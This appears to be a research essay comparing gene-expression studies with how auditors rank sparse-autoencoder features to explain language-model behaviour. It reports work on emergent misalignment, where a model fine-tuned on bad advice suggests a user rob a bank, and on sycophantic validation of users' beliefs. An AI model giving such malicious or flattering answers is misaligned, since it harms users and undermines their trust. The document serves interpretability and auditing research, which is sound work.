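Yang and Tavazoie (2020) used a much more severe stress in *Regulatory and evolutionary adaptation of yeast to acute lethal ethanol stress*, exposing yeast for two minutes to enough ethanol to kill 99% of normal cells. They could compare a significant effect on survival with a change in expression for 754 genes. For 85% of these genes, expression changed in the helpful direction, rising if deleting the gene made cells more likely to die and falling if deleting it made them more likely to survive.

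That is a much better match than in the other yeast studies, but the researchers started with genes that affect survival and checked whether their expression rose or fell, however slightly. A reader of an expression list instead starts with the genes that changed most and wants to know how many of them matter. Yang and Tavazoie also measured expression at 20% ethanol instead of 24.5%. They say that individual genes would have to be tested to show conclusively that the response helps.

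A study of human disease gives weaker evidence for a link between gene expression and function than it first seems to. *FitSNPs* (Chen, Morgan and colleagues, 2008) collected 476 public datasets on gene expression and found that differentially expressed genes were 12 times more likely than other genes to have variants associated with disease. But a gene counted as differentially expressed if it changed in even one dataset, and 19,879 genes did. The list included 99% of the known disease genes because it included almost every gene. Only 16% of the genes on it were disease genes, the same share as expected by chance.

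A stricter list was more useful. Genes whose expression changed in at least 55% of the datasets that measured them were 2.25 times more likely than others to have disease-associated variants. Chen and colleagues applied this cutoff to 21 genes from regions that genetic studies had already linked to type 1 diabetes. Follow-up work had confirmed nine of the ten genes above the cutoff and three of the 11 below it. So expression helped to choose among candidates already narrowed down by genetic evidence. But the score measures how often a gene responds to any condition, so we can't use it to identify which disease the gene contributes to.

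### How far genes resemble features

Several reasons for the mismatch between gene expression and function also apply to features. SAEs often split one concept among several features, so ablating one may do little, as with duplicate genes. The network may also compensate for an ablation. Confounding can occur too, since a prompt about medicine can both activate medical features and cause a cautious answer, even if those features don't contribute to the caution.

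As with gene expression, strong activation can also be a response to a behaviour rather than a cause of it. Suppose a model generates a false statement, then processes that statement while generating the next sentence. A feature for falsehood might fire strongly only at that point and top a ranking that pools activations over the whole reply, although it could not have caused the statement. The order of events is easier to check in a language model than in a blood sample, because the model generates tokens in order and information at each token passes from earlier layers to later ones. An auditor can therefore rule out any feature that fired only after the behaviour.

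The evolutionary explanations don't carry over to SAE features. Bacteria may keep proteins in reserve because their ancestors lived in changing surroundings, and they have few transcription factors for evolutionary reasons. An SAE feature's activation is calculated from the model's current state, with no evolved regulator to switch the feature on when it would be useful. The nearest equivalent to readiness is information that a model computes at one token and uses only at a later one. A feature carrying such information could look useless if an auditor measures only its effect on the next token.

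Activation is also a more direct measurement than expression. A cell still has to turn mRNA into protein, and the case of CTT1 shows how much can change at that step. There is no such step between a feature's activation and what the feature adds to the state. But a gene is a physical part of the cell, while a feature depends on which SAE the researchers trained.

Because of these differences, the percentages from yeast or bacteria can't be used to estimate how many features on a list are bystanders. The studies are better evidence against the inference that if part of a system becomes more active during an event, it must be helping to produce that event. Biologists found this inference plausible, partly because evolution gave them a reason to expect it to hold, but it failed for most of the genes they tested.

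Auditors can also test their lists far more easily than biologists can. According to Gaikani and colleagues, 16 laboratories spent three years making the yeast deletion collection. An auditor with access to a model's weights can rerun the same prompt with one feature removed and everything else unchanged, or use the gradient to estimate the effects of all the features at once. Biologists can't rerun a patient's life with one gene changed, and they can't compute a gradient for a cell.

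## Does correcting for a baseline bring the causal features to the top?

Many genes on an expression list would appear in any experiment. Biologists therefore usually compare the list with a baseline, an estimate of what it would contain if nothing relevant had happened, and look for genes that stand out. Researchers who work with SAEs make similar corrections, mainly to remove features that fire on almost every text. A corrected list is more specific to its text, but the causal features will be at the top only if they also stand out from the baseline.

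### Counting against a background

Suppose a biologist has a list of 100 genes whose expression rose after a treatment, and five of them belong to the same pathway, a group of genes that work together on one task. An enrichment test gives the probability that a random list of 100 genes would contain at least five from that pathway. The random lists come from a background set of $N$ genes, of which $K$ are in the pathway. If the real list has $n$ genes and $k$ of them are in the pathway, the probability is

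$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Each term is the number of possible lists with exactly $j$ pathway genes, divided by the total number of possible lists. The terms are probabilities from the hypergeometric distribution.

If the background is a genome of 20,000 genes with 200 in the pathway, a random list would contain one pathway gene on average, and $p$ for finding five is about 0.0033. But most genes are silent in any one tissue, and a silent gene can't get onto the list. If the biologist could detect only 4,000 genes in this tissue, including 160 from the pathway, a random list would contain four pathway genes on average, and $p$ would rise to about 0.37. The pathway seemed enriched only because it is active in this tissue with or without the treatment.

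An auditor can do the same calculation with feature labels. For example, a model might haggle over the price of a car in a transcript where four of the 50 most active features have labels about deception. If 1,000 of the SAE's 100,000 features have such labels, we would expect only 0.5 of them in the top 50 by chance, and $p$ is about 0.0016. But perhaps only 5,000 features ever fire on negotiations, and 300 of those have labels about deception. Then we would expect three by chance, $p$ is about 0.35, and the auditor can conclude from the four features only that the conversation was a negotiation.

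The calculation also treats every entry as an independent draw. If the SAE has split one concept among several features, the four deception features might all reflect a single sentence. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) points out the same problem with genes. Many enrichment methods assume independence, although the expression levels of genes in one category tend to rise and fall together.

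Another popular method, gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), ranks all detected genes by how much they changed, with no cutoff, and measures whether a pathway's genes cluster at one end of the ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1. A pathway of 15 genes scores 1 if they are the 15 genes that rose most, and close to 0 if they are scattered at random. To see what chance would produce, the program shuffles either the sample labels or the genes and recomputes the score many times. An auditor with many transcripts could likewise shuffle the labels that mark which ones show the behaviour. Each transcript's activations would stay intact, so features that fire together would still do so in the shuffled data. This would keep the auditor from mistaking a single event that activates several features for several separate events.

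### How much the choice of background matters

Biologists often get the background wrong or don't report it. Wijesooriya and colleagues examined 186 articles from 2019 that contained enrichment analyses. Of the 197 analyses that used the counting test, only eight described an appropriate background. Most of the others did not specify one, so some may have used the right background. Articles in highly ranked journals did hardly better than the rest.

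The researchers then analysed seven datasets using both the whole genome and detectable genes as backgrounds. On average, only 44% of the pathways found with either background were found with both. In *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) report a larger difference for leukaemia cells treated with a drug. They found 207 enriched pathways with detectable genes as the background, and 601 more with all annotated genes. They count the extra 601 as false positives.

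A bad background can also hide real results. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* compares one list of 729 genes with four backgrounds and finds that the wrong backgrounds created false categories and removed key pathways.

Testing many pathways at once causes further errors. Bora and colleagues tested random lists of genes against a large database of pathways. On average, 10.4 pathways passed $p < 0.01$ by chance. After a standard correction for the number of tests, the average fell to 0.02. An auditor who reads 50 labels and notices a theme has the same problem, though it is harder to see, because they would have noticed many other themes if those had come up instead.

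An auditor can avoid all of these errors by fixing the themes in advance, comparing the list against features that could have fired, and correcting for the number of themes. The result could show that features labelled as deception-related are unusually common among the active ones, but the auditor would need to intervene on those features to learn whether they contributed to the reply.

### Genes that change in almost any experiment

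Using the right background removes genes that could not have been on the list, but leaves genes that respond to nearly everything. *Differential Expression Enrichment Tool (DEET)* describes how Crow and colleagues studied these genes in 2019, using 635 comparisons between pairs of human samples. They gave each gene a prior reflecting how readily it changes across the whole collection. In most of the studies, the prior predicted which genes would change, even though it contained no information about what the study was testing. Genes related to sex, inflammation and the material between cells changed often, while housekeeping genes, which handle basic upkeep in every cell, seldom did.

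In *Differential and spatial expression meta-analysis of genes identified in genome-wide association studies*, Wu, Howard and colleagues (2021) used this prior to check their own results. They started with 269 genes that a large genetic study had linked to depression, and picked the 12 whose expression differed most consistently between the brains of people with and without depression. Of the 11 with an available prior, nine had a prior above 0.73, so their expression might differ in many other diseases too. Only two, with priors of 0.37 and 0.18, looked specific to depression.

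But all 12 genes came from the same genetic study, so genetic evidence also links the nine generic genes to depression. A low prior makes a gene's change in expression more informative about depression, but it doesn't make the gene more likely to be a cause. Across all 269 genes, Wu and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the genetic evidence and the difference in expression.

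Some genes seem to change so readily partly because of their promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. In *Predictive features of gene expression variation reveal mechanistic link with differential expression*, Sigalova, Shaeiri and colleagues (2020) measured how much each gene's expression varies from person to person in 43 tissues. Genes that vary more between people also tended to have higher priors, with a typical correlation of 0.50. The researchers then trained a model to tell the most variable genes from the least variable ones, using only properties of their promoters. Given one gene with a high prior and one with a low prior, this model picked the high-prior gene about 75% of the time, compared with 85% for a model trained on the priors themselves.

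They found a similar pattern in fruit flies. In 44 of 53 datasets in which researchers had altered a gene, the genes whose expression changed in response already varied more between untreated flies than other genes did. Much of an expression list is therefore predictable before the experiment.

Sigalova and colleagues also found that genes linked to disease and common drug targets have higher priors than other genes. A biologist who crossed out every gene with a high prior as noise would therefore remove a group slightly richer in disease genes than the group that was left. Chen and colleagues similarly found that genes that change in many datasets are more likely to have disease-associated variants. Essential genes, which the cell can't do without, have low priors. Their expression is so steady that they rarely get onto a list of changed genes, and correcting the list can't add them.

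A prior can also favour genes that often change. *GEOlimma* computes priors from 602 datasets to help decide which genes really changed in a new experiment. The priors replace a widely used statistical method's assumption that every gene is equally likely to change, which the paper describes as unrealistic. A weak signal is more believable in a gene that often changes, so a high prior makes *GEOlimma* more likely to conclude that the gene changed. Someone looking for genes specific to one disease would instead rank genes with high priors lower. Neither use of the prior measures the effect of deleting a gene.

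### Lowering the scores of common features

The feature score in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* corrects for a baseline in much the same way. Its authors adapted it from TF-IDF, a formula that search engines have long used to find the words that characterise a document. TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the document by the logarithm of one over the share of documents that contain it, so "the" gets almost no weight. For features, the score is

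$$\text{score}_i = \bar f_i \times \log\frac{1}{\text{density}_i}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average activation over the chosen tokens. The researchers gave an auditing model the labels of the highest-scoring features, or the tokens most similar to their vectors.

Suppose one feature has an average activation of 10 and a density of 0.5, and another has an average activation of 3 and a density of 0.001. With natural logarithms, the common feature scores $10 \times 0.69 = 6.9$, and the rare one scores $3 \times 6.91 = 20.7$. The rare feature ranks higher, although its average activation is less than a third of the common one's.

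The correction is strong for dense features and mild for rare ones. A feature that fires on 90% of tokens would need to be about 66 times as active as one that fires on one token in a thousand to get the same score, and a feature that fires on every token always scores zero. But a feature that fires on one token in a million gets only twice the weight of one that fires on one in a thousand, so the order among fairly rare features still depends mostly on activation.

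Density measures how often a feature fires but not how strongly. Suppose two features each fire on 1% of tokens, and both have an activation of 10 on the transcript. If the first usually reaches 10 when it fires and the second usually reaches 1, only the second is unusually active, yet both get the same score. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese models trained to avoid politically sensitive topics, uses a variant of the score that also accounts for the feature's average activation. A simple way to do this would be to divide the activation on the transcript by the usual activation, which would score the second feature ten times higher than the first.

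These scores combine a feature's activation with its rarity, whereas attribution combines activation with the output's sensitivity to the feature. The scores therefore rank features by effect only to the extent that the output is more sensitive to rarer features. The table shows the two features from the example with two possible pairs of gradients.

| Feature | Activation | Score | Attribution if the gradients are 0.2 and 0.01 | Attribution if the gradients are 0.01 and 0.2 |
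|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | 6.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Rare | 3 | 20.7 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

The correction spoils a correct activation ranking with the first pair of gradients and fixes a wrong one with the second. The scores are the same in both cases because nothing in the formula depends on the output. This is true of every variant built from densities and average activations. Guo and colleagues proved that records of activations do not determine effects, and their proof covers all these variants.

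Rarity might still be a useful guide in practice, but the closest evidence is mixed. Sarkar and Deka found that features that fire less often tended to have higher attribution in three SAE designs but not in the fourth. Lowering the scores of common features could therefore help with some SAEs and do harm with others.

Correcting for a baseline also makes sense in general, because a feature that is equally active in a thousand conversations can't by itself explain why the model behaved badly in only one of them. A baseline helps to find what was different about that one. But a rare feature at the top of the corrected list may have nothing to do with the behaviour. If a model flatters a user in a conversation about beekeeping, features for bees and hives will be both active and rare, so they will make up most of the list once the correction has removed features for commas and common verbs.

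### Choosing a baseline for a transcript

The auditor in this example can filter out the features about bees by using other conversations about beekeeping as the baseline. As with genes, the best baseline matches the text in every way except the behaviour.

Densities usually come from a large general corpus, which may be a poor match for the text being audited. A feature that fires when an assistant begins its reply might fire on one token in 10,000 in web pages but on one in 50 in chats. Its weight in the score would be 9.2 with the web pages as the baseline and 3.9 with the chats. An auditor who uses web densities on a chat transcript will rank many features highly only because the text is a chat, just as a biologist who uses the whole genome as a baseline for a liver sample will rank many pathways highly only because the sample is liver.

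A baseline can also be too similar to the behaviour being audited. Suppose a model flatters users in every conversation because a flattery feature is always on. If the auditor computes densities from this model's own conversations, the flattery feature will have a density close to one and a score close to zero. The correction would then push the cause down the ranking because the baseline included the behaviour itself. Essential genes are a similar case, since a cell always needs them and always expresses them.

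Even a perfectly matched baseline leaves in features that respond to the behaviour rather than cause it, such as one that activates on praise the model has already written. That feature rarely activates in other conversations about beekeeping, so no baseline correction removes it.

### Keeping false discoveries under control

After ranking the features by score, the auditor still has to decide how far down the list to read. With thousands of features, some will match any behaviour by luck. Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* with knockoffs, a statistical method that estimates how many features on a list are there by chance.

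For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy, the knockoff. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real features, but the method creates them without looking at the label that the features are supposed to predict. One then fits a single regression to the real features and the knockoffs together, and subtracts the size of the knockoff's coefficient from the size of the feature's own:

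$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a feature adds nothing to what the other features already reveal about the label, its knockoff is just as likely to get the larger coefficient. Such features should therefore produce as many negative values of $W_j$ as positive ones, and the number of strongly negative values is an estimate of how many of the strongly positive ones are false. To aim for a false discovery rate of $q$, one keeps the features with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

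$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, but knockoffs need more examples than features, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of them, about a quarter. The inequality holds for 129 features only if at most 11 had an equally strong negative value, since $(1 + 11)/129$ is 0.093.

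The paper's conclusion that the other three quarters carry no relevant signal goes too far, because the method limits how many selected features are false but not how many true ones it misses. If an SAE has split positive sentiment among three features that fire together, each may add so little to the other two that the method selects none of them. The 10% is also less certain than it sounds, because it is an average over repeated experiments and is guaranteed only if the knockoffs match the true distribution of the activations. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are zero most of the time.

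Still, the result suggests that activation strength is a poor guide to which features are linked with sentiment. All 512 candidates were among the most active 2% of the dictionary, but the method found clear evidence of a link for only a quarter of them. Among the ten features with the strongest evidence, average activation ranged from 0.10 to 1.68 in no particular order. Rarity would have been a poor guide too, because seven of the ten fired on more than half of the inputs. A density correction would probably have pushed those seven down the list.

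The labels in this experiment are human judgements about the sentences, so the 129 features help to predict whether a review is positive, but the model might not use them for anything. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association "does not necessarily imply causal importance". An auditor could replace the human labels with a record of what the model did. That would bring the test closer to the question of what causes the model's behaviour, but it would still measure only association, and a feature that activates on praise in the model's own reply would easily pass.

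### Ablating features chosen by enrichment

Some researchers have combined the two fields by training SAEs on models of biological data. They take the labels from gene databases and can ablate features as they would in a language model. We can therefore check whether significantly enriched features have larger effects.

Geneformer, the model in three of these studies, takes each cell as input in the form of a list of its genes, ordered by expression. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers. For each feature, he took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested them for enrichment against five databases. About 52% of the 82,525 features that ever fired got at least one significant label. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* found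 that 64% of SAE features in another model, AIDO.Cell, got a label, compared with 34% of raw activations.

Kendiukhov then ablated 50 features with many labels, one at a time, and compared how much Geneformer's output changed for genes that matched the feature's label with how much it changed for all other genes. For the median feature, the output changed 2.36 times as much for the matching genes. The ratio was above 2 for 30 features and above 10 for six.

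These features clearly affect the output, mostly in line with their labels. But each feature's label comes from the genes on which it is most active, and zero-ablation does nothing where a feature is inactive. Ablating a feature will therefore tend to change the output most for those genes, even if the output is no more sensitive to the feature there than elsewhere. The experiment also didn't ablate unlabelled features for comparison, so it can't show that enrichment picks out features with larger effects.

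When Kendiukhov repeated the test on a second model, scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98 and none of the 50 features reached 2, as one would expect if the labels were unrelated to the effects. However, he no longer had the original expression values and set them all to 1, so the model was processing cells unlike any real ones, which makes the failure weak evidence against the labels.

A later experiment on Geneformer did include unlabelled features. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated all 4,065 features that fired often enough at one layer and counted how many features in three later layers changed substantially. The typical feature affected 284 later ones, and the most influential affected 2,138.

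Of the 20 features with the most effects, 12 (60%) had a biological label. Among all the ablated features, 53.8% did, so chance would put about 11 labelled features in the top 20. Labels therefore didn't help identify the most influential features. The paper stresses that 40% of the top 20 have no label, and infers that earlier work missed important features by studying only labelled ones. That is a fair warning, although unlabelled features are, if anything, slightly less common in the top 20 than among all the ablated features.

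This is the most direct test of whether enrichment predicts effects, because it included almost all of the active features at that layer. However, it used only 20 cells, and it counted changes in later features, which don't necessarily change the model's prediction. It also compared features with and without a label, so ranking them by the strength of their enrichment might have done better.

The same paper tested 14 features that Kendiukhov had earlier found to be more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. If such features drive maturity in the model, amplifying them in immature cells should make the model's output more like its output for mature cells. On average, nine of the 14 made it less like that output. All three features from the last layer pushed every cell toward maturity, while all four from layer 11 mostly pushed cells away from it. The shifts were tiny, at most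 0.003 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Even so, an auditor who assumed that features more active in mature cells promote maturity would have got the direction wrong for most of them.

### Effects in the model and effects in the cell

A feature can affect Geneformer's output without reflecting what causes what in a cell. Kendiukhov tested whether the features reflect these causes, using data from an experiment in which biologists turned down individual genes. He looked at 48 transcription factors, each of which controls a known set of other genes. If the model had learned these relationships, turning down a factor should change the features associated with the genes it controls.

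Of the 100 genes that the biologists had turned down, including the 48 factors, 92% changed at least one feature. But only three of the 48 factors changed features that matched their known targets. Retraining the SAE on more kinds of cells raised this to five. The database of known targets is far from complete, so the true number may be higher. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports a related check, in which effects traced through the model's features predicted the direction of a real gene's response 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

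Kendiukhov concludes that the model has learned which genes tend to be active together but little about which genes control which. An enrichment label such as "cell cycle" can therefore be accurate, and ablating the feature can change the model's predictions about cell-cycle genes, even though we learn almost nothing from the feature about what drives the cell cycle. This failure matters less to auditors of language models, who usually care about causes inside the model. But it shows that a significant label implies little, since more than half of the features at this layer had one.

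### A comparison that found features with large effects

The most favourable result comes from a study of EpiBERT, a model that processes DNA sequences together with measurements of which stretches of DNA are accessible in a cell. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* uses matched data from blood, liver and lymph to look for features that distinguish laboratory-grown cells from cells in real tissue.

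The study ranked features by a t-statistic, which is the difference in a feature's average activation between the two kinds of cells, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 57 features passed in an early layer and 215 in a late one. The study used enrichment only afterwards, to describe the selected features. Many of them were linked to transcription factors that define the tissue, such as HNF4A in liver.

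Ablating the selected features had a large effect. *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, which seems to describe the same experiment, puts it at 1.79 standard deviations. Steering with the features also closed 11.2% of the gap between the model's predictions for the two kinds of cells, about 4.5 times as much as a random intervention.

Like the density score, the t-statistic uses no information about the output, so a purely observational comparison can find features that matter. The matched design probably helped, because features that merely indicate liver or blood are active in both members of a pair and largely cancel out. It also helped that the researchers wanted features that represent a broad difference between two kinds of input, since a model that makes different predictions for the two has to represent that difference somewhere. An auditor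 who wants to know why a model gave one particular answer is looking for something narrower.

The ablation tested the selected features as a group, so it supports their selection more than their ranking. Showing that the baseline correction helped would also require ablating an equally large set of features that are just as active but do not differ between the two kinds of cells. The steering experiment did include a comparison with chance, and the selected features did much better, although almost nine tenths of the gap remained.

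## Does comparing two models or two answers find the causal features?

An auditor can get close to a perfectly matched baseline by running the same prompts through a model before and after harmful training, then ranking features by their activation difference. An auditor can also take a good and a bad answer from one model to the same prompt and rank features by how much more they contributed to the bad one, which is called the attribution difference. Researchers at OpenAI have tried both methods and used steering to check the results.

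### Features that became more active after harmful training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If those examples are bad in some narrow way, the model can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind this change in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

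They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's middle layer. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 questions that tend to bring out the misalignment, before and after fine-tuning. They then ranked the features by how much this average rose across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.

The second step tested these 1,000 features by steering. The researchers added each feature to the original GPT-4o at one fixed strength, and a language model graded the answers. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment. They then adjusted the strength for each so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

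Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model gives better evidence about causes than adding it to an aligned one, because subtraction is closer to ablation. Subtraction still differs from ablation, because removing a fixed amount at every token can push the model's state past the point where the feature would be off.

The most effective of the ten was a feature that Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona. In ordinary text, it fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. When the researchers added it to GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. The change in its activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments.

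Another experiment suggests why training would switch this feature on. Adding it to the original model made the answers in every bad-advice dataset more likely and those in almost every good-advice dataset less likely. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore favours activating the toxic persona, even though the advice covers only one subject.

The table shows where the ten features stood in the activation ranking. The last column gives their ranks when Wang and colleagues measured activation on examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions.

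| Feature | Rank on the 44 questions | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

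None of the nine features with the largest rises is among the ten strongest in the steering test. An auditor reading the labels in order would have seen two of those ten in the first 50 and four in the first 100. The order was still informative, because the ten have an average rank of 229. If the order were unrelated to steering, we would expect an average rank of about 500 and only one of the ten in the first 100. The activation difference produced a good shortlist, but the steering test was needed to find the strongest features on it. The ranking may also have missed effective features, since the steering test covered only 0.05% of the dictionary.

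This is the best result so far for a ranking that uses only activations, but Wang and colleagues describe the setting as relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that elicited it and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the largest changes. The last column of the table gives the rankings without the eliciting questions, since an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour wouldn't have them. The four strongest features stayed in the top 100, but two of the others fell out of the top 1,000.

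### Features that became less active

Comparing two models also shows which features became less active, so unlike a top-activation list, it can reveal features that caused a behaviour by not firing. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, applies the same method to the 1,000 features whose activation fell most, this time testing whether adding a feature back to the misaligned models makes them behave well.

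Several features did this, and the one whose activation had fallen most was the most effective. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Every other feature that reduced misalignment also made the models less coherent. OpenAI calls the most effective feature the assistant persona. In normal chats, it is the most active feature on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply.

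Here the same feature ranked first by both activation and steering. But the other nine of the ten strongest features ranked between 66th and 950th, and only three of the ten were in the first 100.

Subtracting these features from the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI infers that they protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona and similar features cause it. An auditor who tested the assistant persona only by removing it from the original model might therefore dismiss it, even though restoring it was the most effective available way to correct the misalignment.

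### A less favourable test of activation differences

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) studied a different kind of damage. They fine-tuned three open models on questions and answers, varying the share of facts new to the model from 0% to 100% in seven steps. Learning new facts made the models worse at recalling old ones. Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.3% of the evaluation questions correctly after training only on facts it already knew, but 17.8% after training only on new ones.

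The MoRFI method selects features whose activation rises or falls steadily across the seven mixtures. An ordinary activation difference uses only the two extreme models. When both methods selected the same number of features, their lists shared only 18% to 41% of them.

The researchers then steered the damaged models with the features that ranked highest by activation difference among those MoRFI had rejected. They used 40 features that had risen and 40 that had fallen, steering each in both directions. Accuracy improved in only 11% of these tests on Llama, 24% on Gemma 2 9B and 33% on Mistral 7B.

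If a change in a feature caused the damage, reversing that change should help, by subtracting a feature that rose or adding one that fell. Half of these tests steered in that direction, and accuracy improved in 62 of 240 (26%). The other half steered in the opposite direction, which one would expect to do harm, yet accuracy improved in 46 of 240 (19%). The direction of the change therefore hardly predicted the direction of the effect for these features. Guo and colleagues found something similar with probe weights, which had the opposite sign to the effect of steering for 21% to 50% of their feature and task pairs, depending on the model.

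Activation differences may still be useful despite the low success rates. The experiment steered only with features that one method chose and the other didn't, and features chosen by both may do better. Steering also did harm in general, since adding or subtracting features that fine-tuning had left unchanged mostly lowered accuracy. MoRFI's best feature beat the best rejected one in 11 of 12 comparisons, but Dimakopoulos and colleagues had picked it from 160 to 713 candidates, and the best rejected feature from only 40.

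Five of the 12 best features MoRFI found were missing from the activation-difference lists. They had changed steadily but not by much, so an auditor who ranked features by the size of the change would not have tested them.

### Scoring the difference between two answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that a feature can change a lot without causing the behaviour, so an activation shortlist may leave out the features that matter most. They replace the method's first step with attribution and need only one model. They choose prompts to which the model sometimes gives a bad answer $C$ and sometimes a good answer $C'$.

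Let $x_t$ be the model's state at token $t$ of the prompt, and $\bar x$ its average over a large collection of prompts. With the decoder direction $d_i$ scaled to length one, the amount of feature $i$ in the state is the projection $p_{i,t} = x_t \cdot d_i$, and its usual amount is $\bar p_i = \bar x \cdot d_i$. Let $L(p)$ be the loss on answer $C$ when the projection is $p$. The loss is high when the model finds that answer unlikely. Replacing the feature's projection with its average changes the loss by

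$$L(\bar p_i) - L(p_{i,t})$$

Computing this exactly for about two million features would take too long, so the researchers estimate it from the gradient. The replacement moves the state by $(\bar p_i - p_{i,t})\,d_i$. Multiplying this move by $g_t$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the state, gives the attribution

$$\delta_{i,t} = (\bar p_i - p_{i,t})\,(g_t \cdot d_i)$$

A positive $\delta_{i,t}$ means that setting the feature to its average would make the answer less likely, so the feature was helping to produce it.

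The researchers average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the tokens of the prompt, calculate it for both answers and subtract:

$$\text{attribution difference}_i = \text{mean}_t\,\delta_{i,t}(C) - \text{mean}_t\,\delta_{i,t}(C')$$

Finally, they average this over many pairs of answers.

The model processes the whole prompt before it generates anything, so each feature's activation on the prompt is the same for both answers, and the difference is zero. The attribution difference isn't zero, because the gradients depend on which answer they are computed for. The table shows this for two invented features at one token.

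| Feature | Distance from average | Slope of loss, bad answer | Slope of loss, good answer | Attribution, bad answer | Attribution, good answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent prose | 3 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Contempt | 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

The prose feature is further above its average than the contempt feature and contributes more to the bad answer. But it contributes nearly as much to the good answer, so most of its score cancels out and the contempt feature ranks first.

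Using only the prompt also excludes features that merely respond to the behaviour, such as one that fires on praise the model has already written. But it misses any feature that first becomes active partway through the reply and steers the rest of it.

Because the baseline is an average, a feature can score highly when it is less active than usual. For example, if the assistant persona feature is below its average and raising it would make the bad answer less likely, both factors in $\delta_{i,t}$ are negative, so the score is positive. The formula also uses the projection onto the decoder direction instead of the SAE activation, so a feature that never fired can get a score if other active features point in a similar direction.

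### A hundred features from each ranking

The first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after OpenAI fine-tuned it to give inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and took the 100 features with the largest attribution differences. Many of these features promoted words obviously connected to misalignment, such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". For comparison, they took the 100 features with the largest activation differences between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one.

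They then steered with every feature on both lists, subtracting it from the misaligned model and adding it to the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. As a control, they marked the typical range of effects from steering with random features. The attribution list contained more features that could steer the models away from or toward misalignment, and its features had a larger average effect in both directions.

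The second case study used a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of answers, the attribution list again did better on both measures. The post plots these comparisons but gives few counts, so we don't know how much better the list did.

The same feature had the highest attribution difference in both studies. Steering with it also increased the bad behaviour more than steering with any other feature on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the feature as long-form political argumentation, based on the texts that activate it most. Steering with it made the model provocative, aggressive and incendiary, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. An auditor who saw it labelled as political argument would probably have skipped it.

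The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of attribution, because the two lists also differed in what they compared. The attribution list was based on two answers from a single model, and the activation list was based on two models. Some of the advantage could come from using paired answers, which focus on the behaviour more closely than a pair of models does. One could test this by also ranking features by how much their activation differs between the bad and good answers as the model writes them.

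The comparison also covers only the first 100 entries of each list. Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 features, and six of their ten strongest ranked below 100th. For someone who can test a long shortlist, using activation differences would be less of a disadvantage than these results suggest.

### How narrow training helps the comparison

Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes whatever the two share. A feature for commas is about as active before fine-tuning as after, so it cancels out however strongly it fires. Everything that training changed remains, whether or not it affects the behaviour. The method should therefore work best when training changed little besides the behaviour, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

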